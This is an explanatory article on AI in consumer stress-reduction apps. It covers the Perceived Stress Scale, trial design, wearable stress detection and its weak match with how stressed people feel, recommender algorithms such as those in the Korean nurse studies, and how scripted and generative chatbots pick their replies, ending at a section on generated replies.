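# Artificial intelligence in consumer apps for stress reduction: benefit, acceptance, safety and regulation

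## Stress apps, the AI inside them and how stress is measured

A consumer stress app is a program, usually on a phone, that people use on their own to feel less stressed. Most offer some mix of breathing exercises, mindfulness (practice in paying attention to the present moment), a mood diary and short lessons about stress. Many add exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people examine their thoughts and change their behaviour. In cognitive reappraisal, for instance, a user writes down a thought such as "if I miss this deadline I will lose my job", weighs the evidence for it, and looks for a less distressing way to interpret the situation. In its *I'm So Stressed Out! Fact Sheet*, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) suggests downloading an app with relaxation exercises, along with keeping a journal and sticking to a sleep routine.

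Many stress apps now also contain artificial intelligence (AI), which may estimate how stressed the user is, choose the next exercise or hold a conversation. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a randomised trial, describes automated sessions with Woebot, an early mental health chatbot. The sessions lasted five to ten minutes and opened with a mood check-in, followed by a conversation based on CBT and sometimes a mindfulness prompt or a short video. With an app like this, no clinician chooses the exercises, checks whether stress is really the problem or catches the software's mistakes before they reach the user. The case for adding AI therefore depends on how much it lowers stress and on what happens when it goes wrong.

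### Stress, anxiety and depression

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Stress* (2026), defines stress as a state of worry or mental tension caused by a difficult situation, and adds that everyone experiences it to some degree. According to NIMH, stress is generally a response to something external, such as a big test or an argument, and goes away once the situation is resolved, whereas anxiety can occur when there is no current threat. A bad week at work is too short to qualify as generalised anxiety disorder or a depressive episode. For a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder, NIMH's *Generalized Anxiety Disorder* requires worry that is difficult to control on most days for at least six months, plus at least three further symptoms, such as restlessness or fatigue. WHO's *Depression* defines a depressive episode as low mood or loss of pleasure for most of the day, nearly every day,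 for at least two weeks.

In practice the categories overlap. WHO warns that stressful situations can bring on or worsen anxiety and depression, and people who report a lot of stress tend to report symptoms of both. Klein, Brähler and colleagues (2016), in *The German version of the Perceived Stress Scale*, analysed questionnaires from 2,463 people in a representative German sample. Perceived stress had a correlation of 0.59 with symptoms of depression and the same correlation with symptoms of anxiety, so it shares roughly a third of its variation with each (0.59² ≈ 0.35). An app intended for everyday stress will almost certainly attract some people who have a disorder.

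Stress also has two timescales. A stressor is an event or condition, such as a row with a colleague or an illness, and the body's reaction to a single event may last only minutes. Perceived stress is a person's judgement of how unpredictable, uncontrollable and overloading life feels over a longer period. A person can have a pounding heart before a job interview in an otherwise calm month, or feel overloaded for a month without any one alarming event. A breathing exercise acts on the short-term bodily reaction, while trials of stress apps mostly measure perceived stress.

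### How the Perceived Stress Scale works

The most common measure in this field is the ten-item Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10), a shortened form of a questionnaire that Cohen, Kamarck and Mermelstein published in 1983. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Perceived Stress*, respondents report how often they had certain experiences in the past month, from 0 for "never" to 4 for "very often". Six items describe trouble, such as getting upset over something unexpected or feeling that difficulties are piling up too high to overcome, and four describe coping, such as feeling confident about handling personal problems. The scorer reverses the four coping items (numbers 4, 5, 7 and 8), so that "very often" counts 0 and "never" counts 4, and then adds up all ten. The total ranges from 0 to 40, and a higher total means more stress.

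Suppose a respondent's answers to the six trouble items add up to 12, and she answers the four coping items with 3, 2, 2 and 1. Reversed, the coping answers become 1, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 8, so her total is 20. The average in the German sample was 12.57, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 6.42. Her score is a little more than one standard deviation above that average. Unemployed people in the sample averaged 15.39.

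Klein and colleagues hold that the PSS-10 has no cut-offs for sorting such totals into categories, because it is not a diagnostic instrument. Georgetown University's *Cohen Perceived Stress Scale PSS-10* does use categories, with 0 to 13 as low stress, 14 to 26 as moderate and 27 to 40 as high. Klein and colleagues' reading is safer, because a total of 27 does not show that someone is ill and the step from 13 to 14 marks no particular change in stress.

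The PSS-10 covers the past month, so participants who fill it in at the end of a two-week trial are also describing about two weeks before they had the app. If they answer literally, any benefit should look smaller than it was. According to the University of Texas at Arlington's *Perceived Stress Scale* (2021), the scale's power to predict later outcomes probably falls off rapidly after four to eight weeks, because daily hassles, major events and coping resources keep changing. A good score at the end of a trial is therefore weak evidence about stress a few months later.

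A four-item version, the PSS-4, uses items 2, 4, 5 and 10 and is scored from 0 to 16. It suits telephone interviews and other settings where time is short, though Klein and colleagues cite a community study that found its internal validity insufficient. Other researchers prefer the stress subscale of the DASS-21, the 21-item version of the Depression Anxiety Stress Scales. Its seven stress items cover the past week and focus mainly on signs of tension, such as trouble winding down, irritability and over-reacting. Because depression and anxiety each have seven items too, the DASS-21 lets researchers check whether an app changed stress in particular or distress in general. A one-point change on the DASS-21 is not equivalent to a one-point change on the PSS-10, so results must be converted to a common unit before they can be compared.

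### Effect sizes and control groups

That common unit is the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Cohen's d and Hedges' g are two versions of it, and g corrects for small samples. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In an invented trial with 100 stressed employees, half get an app for eight weeks. Both groups start with an average PSS-10 score of 22. At the end, the app group averages 17.5 and the comparison group 21, with a standard deviation of 7. Dividing the 3.5-point difference by 7 gives g = 0.5, a medium effect. On the 40-point scale, this difference is equivalent to moving three or four of the ten answers by one step, such as from "fairly often" to "sometimes". If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the app group end up below the comparison group's average,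 compared with 50% if the app had no effect. The improvement is worth having, but nearly a third of the app's users are still more stressed than the average person who went without it.

The app group in this example improved by 4.5 points, but the comparison group also improved by one point without an app. Some improvement without an app is normal. WHO notes that for many people stress goes down over time, as the situation improves or as they learn to cope, and people are likely to look for help when things are at their worst. Anyone who compares only the app group's scores before and after therefore credits the app with recovery that would have happened anyway.

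A trial's result depends heavily on what the comparison group gets. A waitlist control group gets nothing from the researchers until the trial is over. In *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*, for example, the control group could use the app only after 12 weeks, though everyone continued to receive usual care. An active control group gets some other plausible help, such as a leaflet or a different app. The first trial of Woebot, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), recruited 70 people from a university community and compared Woebot users with an information control group, according to *Next-Generation Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*.

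*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) argues that a waitlist comparison cannot separate the effect of a treatment from the effects of expectancy and attention. People with a new app expect to feel better, and the PSS-10 relies on their own reports of how they feel. The same app will therefore tend to look better against a waitlist than against an active control, and an effect of 0.2 against a good rival app may be more impressive than a larger effect against a waitlist. A trial that compares an AI app with a waitlist also tests the whole app, including any breathing exercises. To find out what the AI adds, researchers would have to compare the app with the same app without the AI.

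### The kinds of AI in a stress app

"AI" can mean several quite different programs here, and one product may contain more than one of them.

A stress estimator uses data such as heart rate, other sensor readings or the wording of messages to estimate how stressed the user is. A recommender chooses which exercise to offer. For example, one South Korean system for nurses chooses among mindfulness, storytelling, laughter therapy and exercises from acceptance and commitment therapy (a relative of CBT), partly based on what suited similar users.

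Chatbots come in two main designs, scripted and generative. A scripted chatbot selects every reply from text that people wrote in advance, following the branch that matches the button the user taps or the keyword they type. A generative chatbot composes new replies with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on a great deal of text to produce likely continuations and then trained further in helpful conversation. Only with a scripted chatbot can the maker read every sentence it will ever send before any user sees it. A generative chatbot, however, can respond to what the user actually wrote. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* describes rule-based designs as having limited understanding of meaning and little flexibility.

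A crisis detector scans what users write for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide, and triggers a different response if it finds any. Woebot used this kind of automated triage and prompted users to seek other help when they disclosed a risk.

Researchers do not apply these labels consistently. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, found that one review classed Woebot as "retrieval-based" (choosing from stored replies), while another classed it as "AI-driven". A finding that "AI chatbots reduce stress" may therefore be based on programs that do not generate their own replies.

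### What researchers have studied

The broadest survey of AI tools for stress that people use by themselves is *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management* (Reyes, Teo and Hartanto, 2026). The researchers searched six databases in September 2025 and found 3,008 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 173 papers in full and kept 35, including 11 randomised controlled trials. Each study had to be peer-reviewed, collect data from people, and concern a tool that users started and managed themselves without a clinician's oversight. They sorted the studies by what the AI did for the user, and the last column below follows their suggestions for judging each function.

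| Function | Studies | Example | What to judge it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological intervention | 13 | The South Korean recommender for nurses | Stress and related outcomes |
| Behavioural support | 10 | Moa, a chatbot that works on students' time management and procrastination | Adherence and changed behaviour |
| Psychoeducation | 4 | Rover, a chatbot for fathers of newborns | Accurate, understandable information |
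| Companionship and emotional support | 5 | PsyBot, a chatbot built on psychological first aid | Perceived support and emotional relief |
| Monitoring, detection and triage | 3 | EUSTRESS, which uses heart signals to detect exam stress in medical students | Accuracy, timeliness and suitable feedback |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. A chatbot that delivered a mindfulness course to students in Hong Kong counts as behavioural support, while the nurses' mindfulness modules count as psychological intervention. The categories are still useful because success at one function does not imply success at another. For example, people may find a chatbot comforting without becoming less stressed, and an accurate stress estimate helps only if it leads to something useful.

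Reyes and colleagues assessed study quality with the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool, a checklist with five criteria for each type of study design. Two of them rated every study independently, agreed in 83.8% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The three qualitative studies met all their criteria. Most of the randomised trials did well on randomisation, similarity of the groups at the start and complete outcome data, but were less consistent on blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment). Weak blinding matters more here than in a trial that measures its outcome with a blood test, because the participants know which treatment they received and rate their own stress. The non-randomised studies mostly failed to rule out other explanations for the changes they found.

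Reyes and colleagues concluded that the literature does not yet support a meaningful pooled effect size because the studies were mostly early-stage and used too many different systems and scales. They also found that few researchers had looked systematically for wrong or inappropriate output, and that published reports emphasised favourable results. Sixteen of the 35 studies recruited university or medical students, who may well find an app easier to use than older people do.

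The review's evidence is also limited by the types of chatbot tested. Thirteen of the studies tested scripted or rule-based chatbots, while five tested chatbots built directly on an LLM such as GPT-3 or GPT-4. Only one of those five studies was a randomised trial. Most of what researchers know about chatbots and stress therefore concerns scripted or rule-based systems, which developers have been moving away from.

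### From scripted bots to general-purpose chatbots

Conversational programs go back to ELIZA in 1966, and for decades afterwards developers relied on prewritten scripts and if-then rules, according to *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*. The mental health chatbots of the late 2010s still worked this way. Well-known examples included Wysa, Tess and Woebot, which started on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). In 2020, GPT-3 gave developers a model that could write its own replies, and OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Woebot's maker retired the app on 30 June 2025. Golden and Aboujaoude attribute the closure to regulatory uncertainty and a broader preference for generative systems. Wysa has since put generative AI inside a fixed framework. Newer LLM-based products include Ebb from the meditation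 company Headspace, Nova from Unmind and Ash from Slingshot AI.

ChatGPT also gave stressed people an alternative to stress apps. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), distinguishes purpose-built chatbots, which developers design for a task such as teaching breathing exercises, from general-purpose chatbots, which answer questions on nearly anything and which many people use for emotional support anyway. Purpose-built chatbots can be scripted, as Woebot was, or generative, as Ash is. ChatGPT is general-purpose and generative.

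Purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots also overlap. Developers often make a purpose-built chatbot by adding instructions, further training data or both to an existing LLM, so the two kinds may share much of their underlying technology. They may differ in features such as guardrails, which are rules, filters or second models that limit what a chatbot may say or trigger another response. Developers say that purpose-built chatbots also learn from mental health data and therapeutic techniques. GAO nonetheless cautions that both kinds can give confident-sounding answers that are inaccurate or miss the user's personal context, and that neither has the clinical judgement of a mental health professional.

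## Detecting stress and choosing what to offer and when

A stress app can ask users how stressed they are. Answering takes a few seconds and captures felt stress, which is what most trials measure. But people tire of such questions and may ignore them when they are busiest. Many developers therefore use data that a watch, ring or phone collects automatically. The software estimates stress from those data, then decides what to suggest and when, so errors in the estimate carry over into the suggestion.

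### From a pulse to a stress score

A smartwatch shines light into the skin of the wrist and measures how much comes back, which changes as blood pulses past. Software uses the timing of the pulses to calculate heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between heartbeats. At 60 beats a minute, for example, the gaps might be 0.95, 1.04 and 0.98 seconds. Under stress, heart rate tends to rise and the gaps tend to become more even. Some devices also measure skin conductance, which goes up when people sweat, and most record movement and sleep.

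To build a stress detector, developers need stretches of such data, each labeled as stressful or not. Labels are easy to get in a laboratory, where participants rest for a while and then do something unpleasant, such as mental arithmetic in front of an audience, so the researchers know which minutes were meant to be stressful. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) is then trained by adjusting its internal weights until its output matches the labels as often as possible. From new data, it estimates the probability of stress, such as 70% for the last five minutes. The developer chooses the threshold at which that probability counts as stress. A low threshold catches more stress but also raises more false alarms.

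Researchers do not know which minutes of a person's daily life are stressful, so they mostly get their labels through ecological momentary assessment. They send people short questions several times a day about how they feel at that moment.

Commercial devices hide most of these steps. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* describes how the Garmin Vivosmart 4 watch uses HRV to infer the balance between the activating and calming branches of the nervous system. The watch produces a score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, except when it detects physical activity. Garmin calls 0 to 25 a resting state, 26 to 50 low stress, 51 to 75 medium and 76 to 100 high. The algorithm comes from another company, Firstbeat Technologies. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025)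 reports that Firstbeat has not explained the algorithm in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

### Why detection is harder in daily life

In a laboratory, participants usually sit still and the researchers control what happens to them. In daily life, people climb stairs, and their hearts speed up whether or not they are stressed. Excluding periods of movement from the data helps, but posture and time of day can still affect the stress score.

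Excitement is harder to filter out than exercise. In Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), the psychologist Eiko Fried points out that a faster heartbeat can accompany fear, stress, excitement or sexual arousal. *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* found that students reported worse moods in exam weeks than in ordinary weeks, yet their physiological arousal was lower on average. A detector that treats arousal as stress could easily have rated the exam weeks as calmer. Short peaks in arousal coincided with both stressful moments and good moods.

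People also differ in their resting heart rate and how strongly their bodies react, so a classifier that works for one group may fail on a new user. Reyes and colleagues add that developers often train these systems on small datasets in which minority groups are underrepresented, and that consumer devices are less reliable than clinical ones. Comparing users with their own past readings accounts for some of the differences between people, but it takes days or weeks of data to become useful.

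Even a perfect measurement of the body would not fully show how stressed a person feels, because bodily and felt stress correspond only weakly, as Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *MEM-STRESS*, a study of a chatbot that uses data from a smart ring. They see this partly as an argument for sensors, since people have limited insight into their own bodies and a sensor may detect strain that they miss. That is possible, but a disagreement between a watch and its wearer does not by itself show that the watch has detected real strain. If an app promises that its users will feel less stressed, their own ratings are the better guide to whether it works.

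### Garmin scores against students' own ratings

Siepe and colleagues tested on an unusually large scale whether the watch's stress scores matched how stressed people felt. For about three months, students in the Netherlands wore the Vivosmart 4 and answered questions on their phones four times a day, including rating "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the watch's stress scores over the half hour around each answer and checked whether the average was higher than usual when the student felt more stressed than usual. Their stress analysis covered 730 students.

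For each extra point of self-rated stress, the watch score rose by 0.49 points out of 100. A student's move from "not at all" to "very much" stressed, the full six steps, therefore corresponds to an average rise of about three points, while each of Garmin's categories is about 25 points wide. The standardised association was 0.026, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect match. Time of day predicted the watch score much better than felt stress did.

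The slopes also varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 1.29 around the mean of 0.49. If they follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, roughly a third of the students had a negative slope, meaning their watch scores tended to be lower when they felt more stressed.

The researchers compared the watch's scores with students' answers over time windows from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around and after each answer, but the slope never rose above 0.67. Using the highest watch score in each window instead of the average helped only slightly. The sample is a better reason for caution than the choice of analysis. The study excluded people with moderate or severe depression and several other problems, and the students' average stress rating was only 2.43 out of 7. There was therefore little severe stress to detect, and the match might be better among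 people under heavy strain. The watch did better on sleep, and the hours it recorded were clearly related to how well students said they had slept.

Other studies of Garmin watches support this. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in college students, describes a study in which the stress score was associated with energetic good moods but not with agitated bad ones. In another, heart rate alone was more closely related to self-reported stress than Garmin's score was. A high score is therefore not reliable evidence that the wearer is stressed, and an app that treats it as such will often offer help at the wrong time.

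### How many alerts are right

A detector that worked much better than this would still be wrong most of the time if stress were uncommon. Suppose that a user is stressed in 10% of waking hours. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it raises an alert in 80% of stressful hours, and a specificity of 80%, so it stays silent in 80% of the others. Over 100 hours it would produce these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
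|---|---|---|---|
| Stressful hours | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other hours | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 26 alerts, 8 are correct, or about 31%. In a 16-hour day the user would get about four alerts, and on average about one would come in a stressful hour. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because there are nine times as many calm hours as stressful ones.

In a laboratory session split evenly between stress and rest, 80% of the same detector's alerts would be right, only because a larger share of the time is stressful. Accuracy figures can also mislead in another way. When 90% of hours are calm, a program that never raised an alert would classify 90% of hours correctly, compared with 80% for this detector.

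Raising specificity to 95% at the same sensitivity would increase the share of correct alerts to 64%. An easier remedy is for the app to ask a question, such as "How are you feeling?", before it recommends anything. If the alert is false, the user only has to tap once to answer, whereas telling a calm person that they are stressed may annoy them or persuade them that something is wrong.

### Deciding when to step in

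A just-in-time adaptive intervention uses current data to decide when to offer help and what to offer. It has four main parts. Decision points are the moments at which the software considers acting, such as every hour between nine and six. Tailoring variables are the facts it uses, such as the watch score, the latest self-rating or the time since the last prompt. The intervention options might include a breathing exercise, a reappraisal exercise and doing nothing. A decision rule specifies which option to choose based on those facts.

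A simple rule might have the app ask for a stress rating when the user's heart rate has been well above their average for 15 minutes, they have not been moving and the last prompt was more than three hours ago. If the rating is 5 or more out of 7, the app offers two minutes of breathing. Otherwise, it does nothing. People can write such a rule by hand, without machine learning. AI may be involved when software estimates one of the tailoring variables or learns the rule from data.

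*Measuring the Impact of AI-Driven Wellbeing Apps* (2026) describes Malu, a German app for stress and sleep that combines self-ratings with sleep, activity and other data from phones and wearables. A statistical model looks for links that hold for the individual user, such as between short nights and bad days, and a chatbot then makes suggestions at moments the model identifies as suitable. Perceived stress fell in a pilot study, but the study had only 11 participants and no control group, so the result is little evidence of whether the timing or the personal model helped.

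In *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*, Howe, Morshed and colleagues (2022) compared sensor-timed stress exercises with scheduled ones in a four-week study of 86 people. Some participants scheduled their exercises in advance, while others got a prompt when sensor readings indicated stress. The prompted group completed significantly more exercises, but their stress did not fall significantly more, either right after an exercise or over the whole study.

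One explanation is that prompts help people remember an exercise even when the prompts don't arrive at a stressful moment. Participants said the prompts made them feel accountable, though they also wanted some control over the timing. Researchers could test whether the stress estimate helped by comparing sensor-timed prompts with the same number of prompts at random times.

### Learning from ratings

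An app can also use data to choose which exercise to offer. A common method is the contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler with several slot machines must divide coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Similarly, an app must divide its suggestions between the exercise that has worked best so far and others that might work better. "Contextual" means the choice also depends on the situation, such as the time of day or the user's current stress.

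In its simplest form, the software keeps an estimate of how well each exercise works in each situation. After every rating it applies this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (rating − old estimate)

Suppose the estimate for evening breathing exercises is 3.0 out of 5 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the user tries one and gives it a 5, the new estimate is 3.0 + 0.1 × (5 − 3.0) = 3.2. If the next rating is 2, the estimate drops to 3.08. A high learning rate lets the app adapt quickly but makes it overreact to one bad evening. The app usually offers the exercise with the highest estimate, but perhaps one time in ten it picks another at random. Otherwise, it might never again offer an exercise that got a poor first rating.

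In the workplace study by Howe and colleagues, participants gave the highest ratings to exercises that took little effort, but those that took more effort reduced stress the most. A bandit algorithm that learned from those ratings would gradually steer people away from the exercises that helped them most. Developers could use the change in self-rated stress as the reward instead, but stress often falls by itself after a bad moment, so the software would need many observations to tell whether an exercise had helped.

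Most users provide few ratings. An app with ten exercises and four situations has 40 combinations to evaluate, so someone who rates one exercise a day needs almost six weeks to rate each combination once. Developers can supplement these ratings with data from other users, and they can also use more flexible models. In *Artificial intelligence-informed mobile mental health apps for young people*, Götzl, Hiller and colleagues (2022) describe neural networks that forecast mood from a person's past ratings and could choose exercises accordingly, but caution that such systems still need randomised trials.

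### The Korean nurse studies

Nurse Healing Space, the South Korean burnout app for nurses, is the most thoroughly studied recommender in this field. It has four two-week programmes, and each nurse completes two. According to *Development of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tailored Mobile Intervention for Nurse Burnout* (Cho, Cha and Baek, 2024), the app looks at earlier nurses who had the same kind of burnout and benefited from a programme, finds the one most similar to the user, and recommends the programme that helped her or him.

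The software measures how similar two nurses are on 22 variables. For each of the five categorical variables, such as marital status, it adds 0 to the total if they match and 1 if they do not. For each of the 17 numerical variables, it adds the difference between the nurses divided by the range of that variable. If ages span about 38 years, a 45-year-old and a 30-year-old add 15/38, or 0.39. The total can run from 0 for identical nurses to 22. In the researchers' example, a new user scores 8.03 against user A, 5.96 against user B and 7.64 against user C, so she gets the programme that worked for user B, who is most similar to her.

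The software then chooses which results to learn from. It stores a result as a success if one of three burnout scores (personal, work-related or client-related) fell by at least five points. If two of them fell that much, the researchers assumed that something other than the programme was responsible and discarded the result, which excludes some of the largest improvements. The rule also counts a five-point fall as a success even if the nurse just had an easier fortnight at work.

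A further weakness is that the software does not store failures. A programme that many nurses have taken will accumulate many successes, and hence many chances to be the nearest match, even if it often fails. The results are consistent with this problem. Combining the reported percentages gives the following approximate success rates for the 300 nurses who completed both programmes:

| Programme | Times given | Stored successes | Success rate |
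|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter therapy | 210 | 90 | 43% |
| Mindfulness meditation | 170 | 77 | 45% |
| Storytelling and writing | 124 | 51 | 41% |
| Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) | 96 | 56 | 58% |

ACT had the highest success rate, and Cho and colleagues also found that it reduced burnout the most, yet the app recommended it least often. Nurses were not randomly assigned to programmes, so ACT may have gone to those who were more likely to improve. Still, an algorithm that learned well should at least have tried ACT more often.

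The nurses' average score for stress response, which measures symptoms on a scale from 0 to 88, fell from 42.0 to 35.6 over the four weeks, and their burnout and job stress also fell. Because there was no control group, some or all of the improvement might have happened without the app. Cho and colleagues report that later participants were more satisfied and benefited slightly more from their second programme, and present this as evidence that the algorithm improved with more data. But the correlation between order of participation and change in burnout was only 0.14 for the second programme, and it was not significant for the first.

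In a better test, Baek and Cha (2025), in *AI-Assisted Tailored Intervention for Nurse Burnout*, randomly assigned 120 nurses to three equal groups. An algorithm chose the programmes for one group, nurses in the second chose their own, and the third got online information about burnout. Personal and client-related burnout fell most in the group with AI-selected programmes. Stress response, the outcome closest to everyday stress, fell most among the nurses who chose for themselves. This result does not support the claim that AI selection is better for stress, but it does not prove that self-selection is better either, because the significant test (p = 0.017) compared all three groups at once.

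A follow-up trial, *Alleviating Nurse Burnout With an Artificial Intelligence–Selected Mobile Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Intervention* (Kim, Cha and Baek, 2026), compared AI-selected programmes with written information alone. Among the 125 nurses analysed, average burnout fell from 63.0 to 55.3 out of 100 with the app and stayed at about 61.5 without it. But the groups did not differ significantly in how burnout changed over time, nor in job stress or stress response. The analysis excluded dropouts, and the app group started with considerably more stress. Because no group chose its own programmes, the trial cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the exercises.

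Some nurses valued having the choice made for them. One said that, left to choose alone, "I would have picked something I liked, not necessarily what I needed." That is a sensible argument for a recommender, and it fits the workplace finding that people prefer easy exercises. But the only one of these trials that compared the algorithm with free choice found a larger drop in stress response with free choice. An app could reasonably suggest one exercise and keep the others easy to reach.

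### Testing what a sensor adds

*Evaluating a brief smartphone-based stress management intervention with heart rate biofeedback* (Fuhrmann, Lukas and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 166 adults in three groups. One used a CBT-based stress app with biofeedback, which uses a sensor to show people their heart rate so that they can practise changing it. A second used the same app without biofeedback, and a third was on a waitlist. The app had 14 modules, including muscle relaxation, time management and sleep, and participants had 18 days to use it.

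The biofeedback used the phone's accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen when the phone is tilted, to pick up the tiny movements caused by the heartbeat, so no watch was needed. Earlier attempts had used the phone's camera, but room lighting, skin tone and movement can distort its readings. In a preliminary test with nine people, the accelerometer's readings were close enough to those of an electrocardiogram for the researchers' purposes.

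However, this trial mainly compared the biofeedback version with the waitlist. The comparison between the two versions of the app was exploratory, and the trial was small for that purpose. Fuhrmann and colleagues planned for a medium effect of 0.5. They later calculated that they could have detected an effect of about 0.21, but their figure (f² = 0.062) equals a d of 0.5 under the usual conversion for two equal groups. Biofeedback could therefore add a small but worthwhile benefit that a trial of this size would probably miss. Still, sensing may not add much by default, since pooled trials have found smaller effects in apps with stress monitoring.

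### MEM-STRESS: a chatbot that remembers ring data

Sensor data can also shape what a chatbot talks about. MEM-STRESS, which Shimgekar and colleagues built on the large language model GPT-4.1-mini, uses data from an Oura ring. The ring measures HRV only during sleep and supplies most of its summaries once a day, so the chatbot uses day-to-day changes and does not detect stress as it happens.

Its memory has three layers. The bottom layer is an archive of about 160 measurements a day, which the chatbot never reads directly. The middle layer holds short statements about how the previous day differed from the user's average so far. If someone who usually sleeps seven hours slept 5.6, the statement would describe a drop of 1.4 hours, or 20%. Fixed rules produce these statements and label any change under 5% as stable. This threshold is low for something as variable as sleep, because a night 25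 minutes shorter than usual counts as a change. In the top layer, the language model combines these statements with a summary of past conversations into a cautious description of how the user may be doing.

The chatbot uses this material to open the conversation and to pick one of 48 skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which is related to CBT and teaches people to tolerate distress and manage emotions. For example, if the ring data show a raised heart rate, the chatbot is instructed to favour a skill that calms the body. If the user's account conflicts with the data, the chatbot is supposed to go by the user's account.

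Shimgekar and colleagues compared MEM-STRESS with a chatbot that used the same model and skills but remembered only past conversations. Sixty adults from a university community, 30 in each group, had a session every two days for four weeks. The researchers did not randomise participants, whose group depended partly on which of two flyers they had answered. One flyer advertised the chance to try a smart ring.

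Average perceived stress on the PSS-10 fell from 23.9 to 20.5 (14.2%) in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 (3.6%) in the comparison group. The difference between the groups was not significant. In the researchers' statistical model, stress fell by 2.3 points more with the ring, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less. With 30 people per group, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, with an effect size of about 0.74 or more.

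The result is consistent with either a useful benefit or none. The ring group started with more stress, so its stress had more room to fall towards the average. Its members also got a new gadget, and people who answer an advertisement for a smart ring may differ from those who do not. A fairer test would randomise participants and give everyone a ring, but let only one of the chatbots use the data.

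The ring data clearly changed the conversations. The chatbot that used them mentioned physical activity in 71.8% of sessions and sleep in 68%. It suggested one body-calming skill, which includes cold water and slow breathing, in 14.5% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for the other chatbot. In written feedback, 44.4% of the ring group praised how well the responses fitted them, compared with 14.3% of the comparison group. But the two groups rated the recommendations about equally, and most people in both found the suggestions generic or repetitive.

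In the ring group, 48.1% reported problems with the sensor or tracking. The ring logged some runs as swimming. One participant complained that the chatbot had described a night's sleep as bad when they had slept well and the ring's own score was high. In another session, the chatbot interpreted high activity and low recovery as signs of stress, but the participant explained that they had been travelling with their partner. Shimgekar and colleagues recommend that chatbots present such data as a question about the user's day and store the answer with the measurement, so that later conversations can use the correction.

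## How the chatbot conducts a stress exercise

Once an app has selected an exercise, a chatbot can guide the user through it. The chatbot has to interpret each message, decide whether to move on to the next step, and reply. Scripted and generative chatbots do this differently, so they fail in different ways.

### How a scripted chatbot picks its reply

A scripted chatbot first matches the user's message to an intent, one of a fixed list of meanings that the developers expect, such as a worry about work or a request to stop. In an example from Woebot Health (2024), a user types "I'm worried my coworkers don't like me," and a classifier sorts the message into one or more problem categories. Woebot then replies that this sounds like stress or anxiety and a relationship problem, and asks if that is right. If the user agrees, the program moves to the next node in a decision tree, a branching map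 of the whole conversation, and shows the reply stored there.

Woebot Health says its own writers composed every line the chatbot sends and its clinicians reviewed each one. That rules out unforeseen sentences, but the chatbot can still send a reviewed line to the wrong person. For example, it could send a cheerful prompt about gratitude to someone whose father has just died.

Vague messages make such mistakes more likely. Suppose a user types "everything is a lot right now" and the classifier estimates a 31% probability that the message is about work, 28% relationships and 20% sleep. None of these is high enough to act on, so the program needs a fallback, such as a menu or a request to rephrase. *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement* describes MARVIN, a health information chatbot that uses a fallback when confidence is low or when someone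 sends an image. Recognising more phrasings takes more training examples. *A Multilingual Digital Mental Health and Well-Being Chatbot (ChatPal)* reports that the developers of ChatPal, which offers breathing and mindfulness exercises, had only limited data in its four languages.

*Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling* describes a cruder design, the stress-management chatbot Bonobot, which uses keywords to trigger its scripts. A rule based on the word "deadline" might give the same reply to someone who has missed a deadline and someone who has met one. Woebot's system is more elaborate, but when a reporter told it about panicking over a big work deadline, its replies about distorted thinking seemed rote, according to OpenMind's *When Your Psychologist Is an AI*.

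In 2023, Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 160 adults to two weeks with either a scripted version of Woebot or a version with LLM-based generative features (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, 2025). When the chatbot summarised a user's problem and asked for confirmation, users confirmed 69% of the scripted version's summaries and 98% of the generative version's.

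Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied, and most people in both believed they had the generative version. Woebot Health suggests that users may experience being asked to confirm a summary as empathy, even when the summary is wrong. It also notes that the exercise works on the user's thoughts, so it can succeed even if the chatbot doesn't understand them perfectly. Better comprehension is still useful, but this trial gives little reason to expect it to greatly improve a well-designed exercise.

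### What goes into a generated reply

At each turn, a generative chatbot's software sends text to the LLM, which writes the reply. Besides the latest messages, this text may include a system prompt, retrieved material and notes from earlier sessions.

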